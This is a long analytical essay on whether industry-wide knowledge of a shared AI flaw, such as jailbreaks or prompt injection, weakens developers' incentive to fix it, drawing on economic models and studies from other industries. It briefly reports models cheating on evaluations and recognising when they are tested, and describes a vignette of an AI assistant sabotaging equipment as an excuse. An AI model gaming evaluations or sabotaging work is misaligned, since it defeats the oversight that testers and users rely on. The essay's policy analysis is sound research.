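# When every AI developer has the same flaw: does shared knowledge of it license continued deployment?

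## What is the claim that a shared flaw becomes a license to deploy?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build the most capable AI models and sell access to them. They use similar methods, and their models tend to fail in similar ways. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should block, such as help with making a weapon. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or email, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. A *shared flaw* is a failure found in the models of all or nearly all the leading developers. A *distinctive flaw* is a failure the public associates with one developer's model.

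Reputation is one of the things that restrain a developer. A company that people regard as unsafe can lose customers, staff, investment or the goodwill of officials, and that loss is the *reputational cost* of releasing a faulty model. The *license claim* is that common knowledge of a shared flaw lowers this cost. Once everybody knows that every leading model has the flaw, a developer expects less punishment for releasing its own model unfixed, so it is under less pressure to repair it. The word "license" is figurative, since nobody gives the developer permission.

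### The steps

In order, the claim runs:

1. Someone finds a flaw in one developer's model.
2. Tests show that the rivals' models have the same flaw.
3. The finding becomes public.
4. No developer now stands out as the unsafe one.
5. Releasing a model with the flaw therefore costs a developer less in reputation.
6. The pressure to fix the flaw fades.

This claim depends partly on the flaw being the same in every model. To establish that, someone must run comparable tests on all of them, which outside testers struggle to do. Many testers share a single access point with tight usage limits, and some have days where they once had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models have also begun to cheat on evaluations and to recognise when someone is testing them. A flaw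 may therefore seem unique to one model only because nobody had time to look for it in others, or seem shared because hurried testers grouped different weaknesses together.

Even with good tests, whether any developer stands out depends on how finely people compare them. Cisco, which sells security products, tried attacks on 15 flagship models from five developers. When the attacker could adapt over several turns of conversation, every model failed at least some of the time, so in that broad sense the flaw is shared. But the attacks' success rate ranged from 7.89% against the most resistant model to 88.30% against the least resistant.

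*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports an even wider gap in the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough. The testers found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. People who know these costs can single out a developer, which they couldn't do if they had heard only that "attackers can jailbreak every model."

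Flaws also become public less automatically than the list suggests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper describes non-disclosure agreements that keep findings secret, and developers that grade severity by private and inconsistent rubrics, so that one company's most severe category may count as minor at another. Every developer could then know about a flaw in its own model, and many researchers could know about it in several models, without the flaw becoming common knowledge.

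### Why common knowledge matters

Common knowledge is stronger than widely shared knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that she alone knows. Then one student says aloud that the instructor will be late again. Now each student knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end. Nobody has learned anything new about the instructor, but the students can now, for example, all go for coffee, confident that no one will be left sitting there alone.

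Punishing a company takes the same kind of confidence, since losing one customer rarely hurts it. *What is Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) models a seller with two buyers and no court to enforce contracts. Cheating a buyer saves the seller more than the profit it would lose if one buyer stayed away afterwards, but less than it would lose if both did, so a boycott deters cheating only if both buyers join. But each buyer judges deliveries by private standards that the other cannot reproduce, so neither can tell which deliveries the other would consider wrongful. The model's solution is an institution, anything from village elders to a supreme court, that reasons publicly about which conduct is wrongful, so that both buyers know how it classifies conduct and each knows that the other knows. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) includes reputational penalties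 among the punishments that people have to coordinate in this way.

Suppose a bank, a newspaper and a senator replace the two buyers. If all three think one AI developer is the careless one, the bank can cancel its contract expecting the newspaper to report on the company and the senator to ask questions, and the developer faces all of this at once. If they all know instead that every leading model has the flaw, the bank gains nothing by moving to a rival. The newspaper has no single company to blame, and a senator who goes after one company may be asked why she spared the others. All three may still think the flaw is serious, but there is no longer one company that each can expect the others to target.

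This is the best case for the license claim, but it has a gap. The model has a single seller, and the institution in it classifies conduct without ranking sellers. If people already share a rule that releasing an AI model with this flaw is wrong, then common knowledge that five developers broke it means that all five are to blame. Common knowledge excuses developers only to the extent that they face *relative penalties*, which depend on how a developer compares with its rivals, rather than *absolute penalties*, which depend only on how often its own model fails. Rules that people share but do not enforce raise a further worry. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, argues in Harvard Gazette's *Why is your head not exploding* (2025) that a norm survives when people see that everyone else sees its violation punished, hence the old pillories and stocks. If he is right, a norm should weaken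 when everyone sees a violation go unpunished.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their standing in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own private information. In their model, two managers choose in turn, and employers judge them by their choices and the results. If able managers tend to receive similar information, a manager who contradicts her predecessor makes both of them look less able, so she conforms. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, found that managers have an incentive to conform even without this similarity, except in some degenerate cases.

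An even closer parallel is the model in *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd*, by Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev. In this model, a shock forces some firms in an industry to shut down projects. Managers whose projects are bad enough shut theirs down too, even if the shock didn't affect them, because one more failure attracts little notice. Similarly, a developer with an unusually weak AI model might welcome a report that all models fail, and by this reasoning the worst performer gains the most from the license.

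But all these models concern a reputation for skill with investors' money, where comparisons are natural. A customer whose private files leak through a prompt injection may not care that other companies' AI models leak too.

### Releasing is one decision and fixing is another

The license claim treats release and repair as one decision, but a developer decides them separately. The punishment a developer expects at the time of release directly affects the decision to release. Repair continues before and after release and has its own rewards. A developer that fixes a flaw unique to its system merely catches up with its rivals, whereas the first developer to fix a shared flaw can sell something nobody else has. A shared flaw could therefore reduce the expected punishment for release while making repair more attractive, in which case the claim would be right about release but wrong about repair.

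Jailbreaks give some support to this. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies reports that all models remain vulnerable but that certain safeguards are improving, which he credits to effort and investment rather than to the models' greater capability. His team needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on a narrow set of biological requests, and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Somebody had evidently kept working on a flaw that every developer had, but only on the part that looked most dangerous. The license claim might therefore fail for the biological requests and hold for the rest.

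Developers' own rules also affect release. A *safety framework* is a developer's published rules on which risks require which safeguards before release. Companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, with four more joining later. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, such as the models already available. If a framework counts only marginal risk, a rival's release of an equally faulty model can lower the measured risk of the developer's own model, and the developer's rules would then license deployment whatever the public thought.

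A company can also leave a flaw unrepaired without considering its rivals. It may gradually come to accept a known fault because the fault has not yet led to disaster, which Diane Vaughan calls *normalization of deviance*. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the familiar case. Willison (2025), commenting on an essay in which Johann Rehberger applies the term to AI, asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection while it has caused no headline-grabbing economic harm. The fact that a flaw persists is therefore weak evidence for the license claim, which depends on companies comparing themselves with their rivals.

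### How the claim differs from "someone else will build it"

Developers have another argument against holding back that is easy to mistake for this one. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They say competitive pressure prevents any single company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone risks losing to the others.

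That argument is about what restraint would achieve, while the license claim is about the harm release does, so a developer can make either one without the other. A developer with a notorious flaw that no rival shares can still argue that pausing would be futile because its rivals would continue. A company that is a hospital's only supplier can't argue futility, since its restraint would spare patients real harm, but it may still release the model because the same flaw in other models makes the release look ordinary. An agreement to slow down together would address the worry about futility, but not the license claim if every signatory later resumed work with the same flaw in place.

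### The opposite prediction

There is a reasonable argument that publicity about a shared flaw increases the pressure on developers. People may blame a fault in one company's model on that company's carelessness, but the same fault in every model suggests that the industry cannot control what it sells, which is more alarming. Officials also can no longer assume that customers can simply choose a safer product.

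Experiments offer some support for this. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment as an excuse for falling behind; in the other it followed standard procedure. Those who read about the sabotage thought worse of the assistant and of chatbot or human assistants in general, and opinions of the group fell about as much for chatbots as for humans. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and the researchers measured opinions of "AIs" or "humans" in general. This time the bad opinion spread to AIs but not to humans. Manoli and colleagues also cite earlier work by Longoni and others, thirteen experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which an AI's mistake over government welfare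 damaged opinions of other AIs more than a human's mistake damaged opinions of other humans.

The participants were judging imaginary AI systems, though, and couldn't respond by canceling a contract or voting. A lower opinion of AI in general is also not the same as pressure on a particular developer. If the public blames all AI for each failure, a developer bears only part of the damage from its own faulty model and gets only part of the benefit from fixing it, which would support the license claim. Distrust of the industry becomes pressure when somebody can act on all of it, such as a legislature that binds every developer or buyers who can do without the product.

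### What would count as evidence

The most informative cases would be flaws that people first attributed to one developer and later found in every developer's models. It would favour the license claim if, after the second discovery, customers came back, officials dropped their inquiry, and the developer released its next model with the flaw intact, especially if it cited its rivals' results as a reason. If officials instead widened the inquiry to every developer, or large buyers started to demand the repair from all their suppliers, that would favour the opposite prediction.

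To test whether pressure to fix a flaw fades when every developer has it, we can compare shared flaws with distinctive ones that are similarly severe and similarly hard to fix. If the shared flaws lasted longer and developers had put less work into them, the claim that pressure fades would have real support. If developers repaired both equally fast, the claim would be in trouble, even if they had kept releasing models in the meantime. Whether a flaw persists or disappears settles little by itself, since some flaws stay because nobody knows how to remove them, and others may disappear without anyone trying to fix them. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis of 50 published behavioural traits of language models, which has not been peer reviewed. The researchers gave the original prompts to 20 models and found that nearly half of the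 traits had mostly gone, on average about 16 months after they were first described, while three had grown stronger, including the habit of approving of users' preferences. The reported figures do not separate traits common to all developers from traits of one, or show whether anyone tried to fix them.

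## When does learning that rivals share a flaw change what a developer does?

The answer depends largely on whether the penalty for a faulty model depends on how it compares with rivals' models or applies regardless of them. An invented example shows how large the difference can be.

### Three labs with the same flaw

Three AI labs are about to release models that share a flaw. Fixing the flaw lowers a model's failure rate on safety tests from 20% to 5%. Releasing a model earns a lab $120 million, and fixing it before release costs $60 million. The public knows about the flaw in one lab's model but believes that the rivals' models fail only 5% of tests. Then testers publish results for all three, and the public learns that the rivals' models also fail 20%. Amounts below are in millions of dollars.

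Suppose first that a lab is penalized only relative to its rivals, losing 10 for every percentage point by which its failure rate exceeds their average. Before the results come out, a lab that releases its model unfixed appears 15 points worse than its rivals, so it earns 120, loses 150 and ends up at −30. If it fixes the model, it earns 120 minus 60 for the fix, which leaves it with 60, so it fixes the model. After the results come out, an unfixed model is no worse than the others, so the lab keeps 120 if it skips the fix and still gets 60 if it doesn't. It now releases the model unfixed, as the license claim predicts.

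Now suppose that people also reward a lab for being better than its rivals, at the same rate of 10 per point. Before disclosure this changes nothing, because a fixed model only matches what people believe about the rivals. After disclosure, a lab that fixes its model is 15 points better than the others and earns 60 plus 150, or 210, compared with 120 for releasing it unfixed. Fixing is therefore still worth 90. An unfixed release, however, now earns 120 instead of losing 30. A lab that can fix its model will do so either way, but a lab that doesn't know how would have held its model back before disclosure and will release it now.

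Finally, suppose the penalty is absolute, and a lab loses 10 for every percentage point of its own failure rate. An unfixed model costs the lab 200 and leaves it at −80. A fixed one costs it 50 on top of the price of the fix and leaves it with 10. Rivals' results don't affect either figure, so disclosing them doesn't change the lab's decision.

| Penalty | Before: unfixed | Before: fixed | After: unfixed | After: fixed |
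|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | −30 | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Relative, with a reward for being better | −30 | 60 | 120 | 210 |
| Absolute | −80 | 10 | −80 | 10 |

The first two rows differ only in whether anyone rewards the better lab. That difference alone determines whether the license covers leaving the flaw unfixed or only releasing the model.

### Why a failure might cost less in company

The relative penalty needs a justification, since a model that fails 20% of tests does so whatever other models do. One justification rests on what a failure reveals about skill. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) summarises the effect in Scharfstein and Stein's model as sharing the blame, meaning that for any given result, people judge a manager more favourably if she made the same decision as the others.

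In an invented example, half of all managers are able. An able manager receives an encouraging signal for 75% of the projects that will succeed and 25% of those that will fail. A poor manager receives one for half of each. Two managers each act on their own signal. The second invests, and the project fails.

If able managers always receive the same signal as each other, employers' judgment of the second manager depends heavily on what the first one did. If he declined to invest, the two signals differed, so the managers cannot both be able, and hers was wrong. Employers should then lower their estimate of the probability that she is able from one half to one sixth. If he invested too, they should leave it at one half despite the failure. But if able managers receive their signals independently, the estimate falls to one third whatever he did.

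Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers may still copy each other when their signals are independent, but for a different reason. The first manager's investment makes the second more confident that the project will succeed, so she expects investing to make her look able. If the project then fails, she isn't blamed less because the first manager also invested. She would be blamed less only if able managers' mistakes were correlated.

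A shared flaw, then, excuses an AI developer to the extent that people think capable developers tend to get stuck on the same problems. That is plausible for jailbreaks, which nobody has eliminated. It becomes less plausible once one developer has made a particular attack much harder, because the others can no longer blame the difficulty of the problem. A shared flaw is also a poor excuse if people think all the developers skipped the same precaution to save money.

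The prospect of sharing blame can also delay bad news. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, describe a model by Raghuram Rajan in which bank managers hide bad loans, for example by lending more to borrowers who cannot repay. Markets are more forgiving when a shock hits all borrowers, so the banks tend to report their losses together then. In the model of Grenadier and colleagues, managers likewise hold on to failing projects longer before a shock that will give them cover. A developer that expects an industry-wide test soon might, for the same reason, keep quiet about a flaw it has already found.

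Some developers have less use for this cover than others. The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that people with high reputations herd less, because they trust their own information more and a bad outcome harms them less. A developer known for safety may therefore have less reason to take comfort in its rivals' failures. It may also have more to lose from being seen as just like them.

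### One repair can force the next

Under the purely relative penalty, the three labs have two stable outcomes, in which no lab gains by changing only its own decision. If nobody has fixed the flaw, each lab earns 120, and a lab that fixed its model would drop to 60. If everybody has fixed it, each earns 60, and a lab that went back to releasing an unfixed model would drop to −30.

Suppose no lab has fixed the flaw, and then one fixes it anyway. Each of the others now has one rival that fails 5% of tests and one that fails 20%, an average of 12.5%. A lab that doesn't fix its model is 7.5 points worse than this average, so it loses 75 and keeps 45. Fixing the model would leave it with 60, so it does. The last lab then has two rivals with fixed models and even more reason to follow.

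Getting the first lab to move is hard because it gives up 60 and never gets the money back. It then earns 60 whether or not the others follow. The labs as a group also earn twice as much with the flaw as without it, so no lab wants any of them to go first.

This is harder with more labs. If there are five labs and only one of a lab's four rivals has fixed the flaw, the lab would lose only 37.5 by leaving its own model unfixed, which is less than the fix costs. It would fix its model only if at least two rivals had fixed theirs. With these numbers, a lab follows only once more than 40% of its rivals have fixed the flaw.

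### Whether buyers hear bad news or good news

The kind of news that reaches buyers also affects how the labs' decisions influence one another. *Incentives for Quality in Friendly and Hostile Informational Environments* (Fleckinger, Glachant and Moineville, 2017) compares settings where bad products are more likely to be exposed with settings where good products are more likely to be recognised.

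In the model, many sellers each choose between good and bad quality. Good quality has a cost that varies from seller to seller. A good product is worth 1 to a buyer and a bad one nothing. Before paying, the buyer learns the truth with probability *g* if the product is good and *b* if it is bad. A buyer who learns nothing pays *μ*, the probability that an unidentified product is good. A good product therefore brings in *g* + (1 − *g*)*μ* on average and a bad one (1 − *b*)*μ*. A seller will spend at most the difference, *g* − (*g* − *b*)*μ*, on quality.

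Suppose buyers discover a widespread flaw, and *μ* falls from 0.75 to 0.25. If they hear only bad news (*g* = 0, *b* = 2/3), the most a seller will spend on quality falls from 0.50 to about 0.17. Good quality protects the seller from exposure, but that only preserves the price of an unidentified product, which has fallen. If buyers hear only good news (*g* = 2/3, *b* = 0), the limit rises from about 0.17 to 0.50, because proof of quality is worth more when buyers distrust products without it. If both kinds of news are equally likely, the limit doesn't change.

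The same discovery can weaken the incentive to fix a flaw, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. The weakening resembles the case with a purely relative penalty. The strengthening goes further than the case with a reward, where the value of fixing stayed at 90, and it contradicts the license claim.

Fleckinger and colleagues also find that good-news settings always have a single equilibrium, meaning one outcome in which sellers' choices and buyers' beliefs are consistent. Sellers free-ride in these settings because buyers become more trusting when others improve, so each seller has less need to prove itself. Bad-news settings can have several equilibria, because one seller's improvement raises the price of all unidentified products and gives other sellers more to lose. Some of these settings have two stable outcomes with a tipping point between them, much like the case of the three labs.

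But a low-quality outcome isn't always stable. In one of the paper's examples, buyers hear only bad news, *b* is two thirds and sellers' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. There are two equilibria, one where no sellers supply good quality and one where half of them do. The first fails the paper's stability test. If buyers start paying even 0.03 for an unidentified product, the sellers with the lowest costs start supplying good quality, the true value of such products rises to nearly 0.06, and the price keeps climbing until half the sellers supply good quality.

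Safety testing of AI mostly produces bad news, because a successful jailbreak proves that a model has a weakness but a failed attempt proves very little. FAR.AI's cost estimates for the two models on which it found no universal jailbreak are closer to good news, since they give buyers a reason to choose those models. According to Fleckinger and colleagues, when money for monitoring is limited and fewer than half the products are good, shifting some of it from exposing bad products to identifying good ones raises quality. By that reasoning, when every model has a flaw, testers would do more to raise quality by certifying the first model without it than by exposing the flaw in another.

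The model is a limited guide to AI. In it, no single seller is large enough to change the market, and buyers who learn about a product learn the exact truth. Sellers also never withhold a product, so the model applies to whether a developer repairs a flaw but not to whether the developer holds back an AI system.

### Losses that fall on the whole industry

A *collective penalty* is a loss that every lab suffers because of the industry's overall record. For example, people might stop using any lab's AI for sensitive work. Suppose each of the three labs loses 6 for every percentage point of the industry's average failure rate and faces no other penalty.

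If one lab fixes its model, the average falls from 20% to 15%, which saves that lab 30. The fix costs 60, so it isn't worth doing alone. If all three labs fix their models, the average falls to 5% and each saves 90, more than the fix costs. But each lab would do better still by leaving its own model unfixed while the other two fixed theirs. The collective penalty, unlike the relative one, therefore has only one stable outcome, in which no lab fixes its model. Public anger at the industry could hurt every lab without leading any of them to fix the flaw.

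The two penalties work much better together. If the labs face the purely relative penalty and the collective one, each gets 0 when nobody has fixed the flaw and 30 when everybody has. The first lab to fix it drops to −30 while it is alone. But its repair makes the second lab look bad by comparison, and the second lab's repair makes the third look worse. Once both have followed, the first lab has 30. A lab that expects this has a reason to go first, which it never had under the relative penalty alone. The labs also no longer have a common interest in keeping the flaw.

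A collective loss can also outlast its cause. In the model in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996), buyers judge each member of a group partly by the member's own record, which they see imperfectly, and partly by the group's past behavior. Members would have no reputational reason to behave well if buyers saw nothing of their individual records, while seeing those records fully would make the group's reputation irrelevant.

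A 1993 working-paper version applies this to corruption. Some agents never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists who weigh the gain from cheating against the damage to their reputation. An employer may find out that an agent has cheated before, and offers the more valuable work only to agents it trusts enough. Tirole then supposes that cheating becomes more tempting for a single period, and the agents working at the time cheat. Having done so, they have little reason to reform. Because so many agents are corrupt, employers become suspicious of everybody, including newcomers who have done nothing wrong. If the suspicion lasts long enough, the newcomers have too little to gain from honesty and cheat too, so the corruption continues after the original agents have gone. A brief crackdown doesn't reverse it, although Tirole presents this asymmetry between a brief temptation and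 a brief crackdown as an example and not as a general result.

Something similar could happen to AI developers if buyers cannot tell which models have been fixed. A developer that paid for a fix would still face the distrust its rivals had earned, so it might decide not to bother. The shared flaw would then persist for a different reason than the license claim gives. It would be hurting every developer badly, but none could end that harm by fixing its own model.

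The comparison with AI is loose, however. In Tirole's basic model a stain on an agent's record never disappears, and he notes that an agent might return to honest behaviour if people could forget. AI developers replace their models often, and testers can examine each new one from scratch. There are also only a few leading developers, so their records are much easier to track than those of a large population.

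### Penalties that nobody can impose on everybody

The absolute penalty seems to rule out the claim that shared knowledge of a flaw licenses continued deployment. But somebody has to impose the penalty, and they may hesitate if it means shutting down the whole industry.

Acharya and Yorulmazer show how this can happen with banks. In their model, two banks each choose one of two industries to lend to. If one bank fails, the regulator lets the survivor buy it at a discount. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders, who would run the banks less well. The regulator rescues both banks if selling them to outsiders would waste more than a rescue would cost.

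The banks know this when they choose where to lend. Suppose each has an 80% chance of success. If they lend to different industries, they both fail 4% of the time, and each has a 16% chance of surviving while the other fails. If they lend to the same industry, they succeed or fail together, so they both fail 20% of the time. A bank that chooses the same industry as its rival gives up a 16% chance of buying that rival cheaply and gains an extra 16% chance of a joint failure that ends in rescue. It copies its rival if a rescue is worth more to its owners than the cheap purchase.

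The regulator would like to promise never to rescue a bank, but the banks won't believe it, because once both have failed, a rescue is the better choice. The regulator can make a rescue less attractive to the owners by taking part of their shares, but if it takes too much, they no longer have enough at stake to run the bank well. When Acharya and Yorulmazer make one bank larger than the other, the small bank wants to copy the large one, while the large bank prefers to be different because it can then buy the small bank if that fails. They cite a study by Jain and Gupta that fits this pattern. It found that US regional banks followed the lending decisions of 24 large banks before the debt crisis of 1982–84.

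In the three-lab example, suppose an official is in charge of the absolute penalty but will waive it if all three labs release unfixed models, because enforcing it would leave the country without any models. Each lab then keeps 120 as long as nobody fixes the flaw. Once one lab offers a fixed model, the official can penalize the others, and releasing an unfixed model again leaves a lab at −80. The rule still sets an absolute standard, but in practice each lab's penalty depends on what its rivals do, so the two stable outcomes return.

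How far this applies to AI depends on how much officials think they would lose by withdrawing every faulty AI model. They could restrict one use, such as access to email accounts, and leave the rest of the industry running, which is harder to do with a failed bank. Banks in the banking model also choose to resemble each other, whereas AI developers may share a flaw because they use similar methods. The hope of lenient treatment could still discourage a developer from paying for a different approach.

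### Can buyers tell developers apart, and do they pay for safety?

Which penalty developers face depends heavily on how much detail buyers see. Suppose the three labs' models fail 30%, 20% and 10% of tests, and that a fix still costs 60 and brings any of them down to 5%. If buyers hear only that every model fails, no lab stands out and the relative penalty disappears. If they learn the actual rates, the worst lab is 15 points above its rivals' average and has to fix its model. The lab at 20% now has rivals at 5% and 10%. Leaving its model unfixed would put it at −5, so it pays for the fix too. The best lab is then 5 points above the other two, but it leaves its model alone because it loses only 50, less than the fix costs.

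When the figures are precise, even a purely relative penalty puts pressure on most of the labs, starting with the worst performer, which would otherwise have the most to gain from blending in with the crowd.

Such figures exist for AI. A buyer who reads Cisco's or FAR.AI's results can see which developers' models resist attacks better, at least for the models and attacks tested.

*The Quality of Information and Incentives for Effort* (Moav and Neeman, 2023) finds that, beyond a certain threshold, more precise information about a seller's performance can weaken its incentive to supply high quality. Both very accurate and very inaccurate signals may destroy the incentive altogether. The result holds for one plausible equilibrium of the paper's model, so it doesn't show that AI rankings have this effect, but it is a reason not to assume that finer rankings always add pressure on developers.

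Rankings also show only that buyers could choose the safer developer. Buyers' contracts would show whether developers that score badly lose customers to those that score well when price and capability are similar. Surveys are weaker evidence, because a buyer can rank safety first and still choose the cheaper or more capable model.

Buyers probably have more reason to pay for some repairs than for others. A bank whose files leak through a prompt injection suffers the harm itself, so it should be willing to pay more for a model that resists such attacks. With that reward available, learning that rivals share the flaw makes fixing it no less attractive. But when a stranger uses a jailbreak to get help with a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who never bought the model. The bank has little reason to pay extra to prevent that, and may even prefer looser safeguards if the model then refuses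 fewer ordinary requests. The reward for preventing these jailbreaks would have to come from someone other than customers like the bank, such as a government that buys only from developers whose safeguards resist such attacks.

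## What happened in other industries when a fault proved to be widespread?

Whether rivals' failures excuse a company depends partly on how people assign blame. The social psychologist Harold Kelley argued that people explain a failure partly by looking at how others did. If one student fails an exam, she probably didn't study, but if the whole class fails, the exam was probably too hard. By the same reasoning, a flaw in every AI model looks like a limit of the technology.

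### Who gets the blame

Consumers sometimes blame a brand less for a product-harm crisis when such crises are common in its industry. *Base-rate information in consumer attributions of product-harm crises* (Lei, Dawar and Gürhan-Canli, 2012) found this effect among people who thought well of the brand and had heard that its crisis resembled the others. Without the information about similarity, people who thought well of the brand blamed it less when crises were rare, apparently because they treated its crisis as an exception. When people thought badly of the brand, information about how common or similar the crises were didn't change how much they blamed it.

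A developer that hopes to escape blame because its rivals have also failed would therefore need an already good reputation and a public that has heard the failures are alike. This is a difficulty for the claim that shared knowledge of a flaw licenses continued deployment. The developer with the weakest model has the most to gain from seeming no worse than its rivals, but their failures may not help it if its reputation is already poor.

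A well-regarded developer, on the other hand, could benefit repeatedly from a flaw being common. Consumers who excused a brand's first crisis because other brands had suffered similar ones tended to excuse its second as well, while those who had treated the first as an exception were unlikely to do so again. However, the study measured blame, and people who blame a brand less may still stop buying from it.

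The experiments by Manoli and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion, because one assistant's sabotage damaged people's opinions of other AIs. Participants rated how likely AIs and humans were to act immorally, for instance by doing something illegal against orders, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, participants who had read about an AI that followed procedure rated AIs in general at 2.51, while those who had read about the saboteur rated them at 3.61. The two groups rated humans in general at 4.05 and 4.15, respectively.

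The saboteur itself scored 2.79 points higher than the AI that followed procedure, and the score of AIs in general rose by about two fifths of that. In the first experiment, participants rated chatbot assistants instead of AIs in general, and the group's score rose by more than three fifths of the individual's increase. The experiments differed in other ways too, but a bad opinion may spread more easily within a narrow group, such as the leading developers' models. Manoli and colleagues suggest that it spreads because people see AIs as much alike, but they did not test this explanation.

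These results are compatible with the ones on brands, because people could think worse of AI as a whole and still blame each developer less. Manoli and colleagues measured how one AI's misconduct affects opinions of other AIs, while Lei and colleagues measured how other brands' failures affect how much people blame a particular brand.

But if people judge all AI by one model this readily, comparative tests will change their opinions less. Someone who decides that all AI is unsafe after reading about one model learns little when testers find the same flaw in the rest. She never thought the first developer was much worse than the others, so the discovery helps that developer less than the license claim assumes.

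People can also judge an AI system differently from the company behind it. Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people read about a risky decision by a human, an AI or a corporation. When the decision caused harm, people blamed the AI less than the human or the corporation. Other studies found that people blamed service robots for mistakes less than they blamed the firms that deployed them. A developer therefore can't count on people to blame its model instead of the company.

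### Do people offend more readily when others do?

People who excuse a common offence might also be more willing to commit it. *Corruption as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by Corbacho, Gingerich and colleagues, starts from the theory that a person's gain from corruption depends on how corruptible she thinks others are. If so, someone who comes to believe that corruption is widespread should become more willing to take part.

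Researchers tested whether perceiving corruption makes people more willing to take part in it with a 2013 survey of 4,200 adults in the metropolitan area around Costa Rica's capital, according to The Tico Times' *Perceived corruption actually corrupts, says development bank survey* (2015). Respondents who heard that corruption was rising were 28% more likely than a control group to be willing to bribe a police officer, as WCO News' *Perceived corruption leads to actual corruption* (2017) reports. But they were only saying what they would do, and they had no more to lose by answering truthfully than by answering falsely.

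In an experiment reported in *The Curse of Good Intentions* (Cheeseman and Peiffer, 2021), 1,200 people in Lagos, Nigeria, played a game for real money in which they could bribe a referee to do better than a rival. The experiment tested five messages about corruption or efforts to fight it. According to *Message misunderstood*, the messages mostly failed to discourage bribery, and three of the five encouraged it.

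The messages typically increased bribery among players who already thought corruption was widespread. Among the rest, most messages had no effect, but one that stressed what corruption costs taxpayers reduced it. Cheeseman and Peiffer think the messages backfired mainly by reinforcing the belief that corruption was everywhere. If AI customers react similarly, later headlines about jailbreaks could weaken their resolve more than the first one did.

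Results from other countries are mixed. Cheeseman and Peiffer report that anti-corruption messages did not affect people's willingness to bribe in the South African town of Manguzi. In Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea, an experiment with more than 1,500 people tested four messages. Three had no significant effect on attitudes to reporting corruption, but the fourth, which presented corruption as a local problem, made people more favourable to reporting it. In Jakarta, a survey of 1,000 people tested four quite different messages. All of them made people more worried about the harm corruption does, but the messages also made people less willing to join an organisation or a protest against it.

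The Jakarta result may be the most relevant to AI because it concerns the people who apply pressure rather than the offenders. Customers or voters who hear that every AI model has a flaw might take the flaw more seriously but do less about it.

### Did companies copy one another's accounting?

Companies have more to lose than survey respondents, and investors and regulators watch them more closely. Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015), in *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management*, collected 2,376 restatements (published corrections to past accounts) from 1997 to 2008 that revealed US companies had overstated their profits. They tested whether other companies in the same industry or metropolitan area became more likely to start overstating theirs.

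Companies in the same industry might overstate their earnings at the same time because they are under the same pressure, rather than because they are copying each other. On average, 2.6 years passed between the start of an overstatement and the restatement that revealed it. A company that started overstating during that time could not have been reacting to the restatement, so Kedia and colleagues counted only companies that started after it as copying, and controlled for those that started before.

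In an average year, 2.4% of companies started to overstate their profits. In 1997–99, companies in industries with many recent restatements (the 75th percentile) were about 15% more likely to start overstating profits than companies in industries with few (the 25th percentile). In 2000–02, they were 11% more likely. Because so few companies start in any year, even the 15% difference amounts to only about one extra company in 300.

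Companies tended to manipulate the same kind of account, such as revenue, that the restating company had corrected. They were more likely to copy large companies and companies that had announced the restatement in a press release. The study found no copying after the most severe restatements. It also found none when the restating company faced a class action from investors or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

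This pattern fits well with the claim that shared knowledge of a fault licenses people to continue it. Managers may learn from a rival's restatement that overstatement is common and carries little penalty, unless they also see the rival punished. The finding about severity suggests a limit, since managers apparently did not take a rival's extreme misconduct as permission for their own.

The evidence on enforcement is weaker than it appears, though, because the SEC rarely acted. In 2001, for example, it pursued only 19 of the 110 companies that announced restatements. With so few cases, the study could have failed to detect copying that did occur.

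Kedia and colleagues also report that copying within industries stopped in 2003–05, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 brought in stricter rules, and resumed in 2006–08, perhaps because enforcement no longer deterred companies as much. But the estimated effects in the two periods were close, with coefficients of 2.68 and 3.09, compared with 5.30 in 2000–02. Only the 2006–08 estimate was statistically significant, but two such similar figures are weak evidence that copying stopped and then resumed. According to Columbia Magazine, the researchers do not claim they can prove that any specific company overstated its earnings on purpose.

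A later study, *Do Cohort Restatements Generate Contagion?* (Lewis-Western, Seidel and Wilkins, 2026), casts doubt on whether the copying happened. It reproduced the original results but found that they depended on how the key variables were measured. With less measurement error, the data mostly showed other companies overstating profits at the same time as the restating company, then reporting less aggressively after its restatement. Companies with the most liberal accounting were particularly likely to become more careful.

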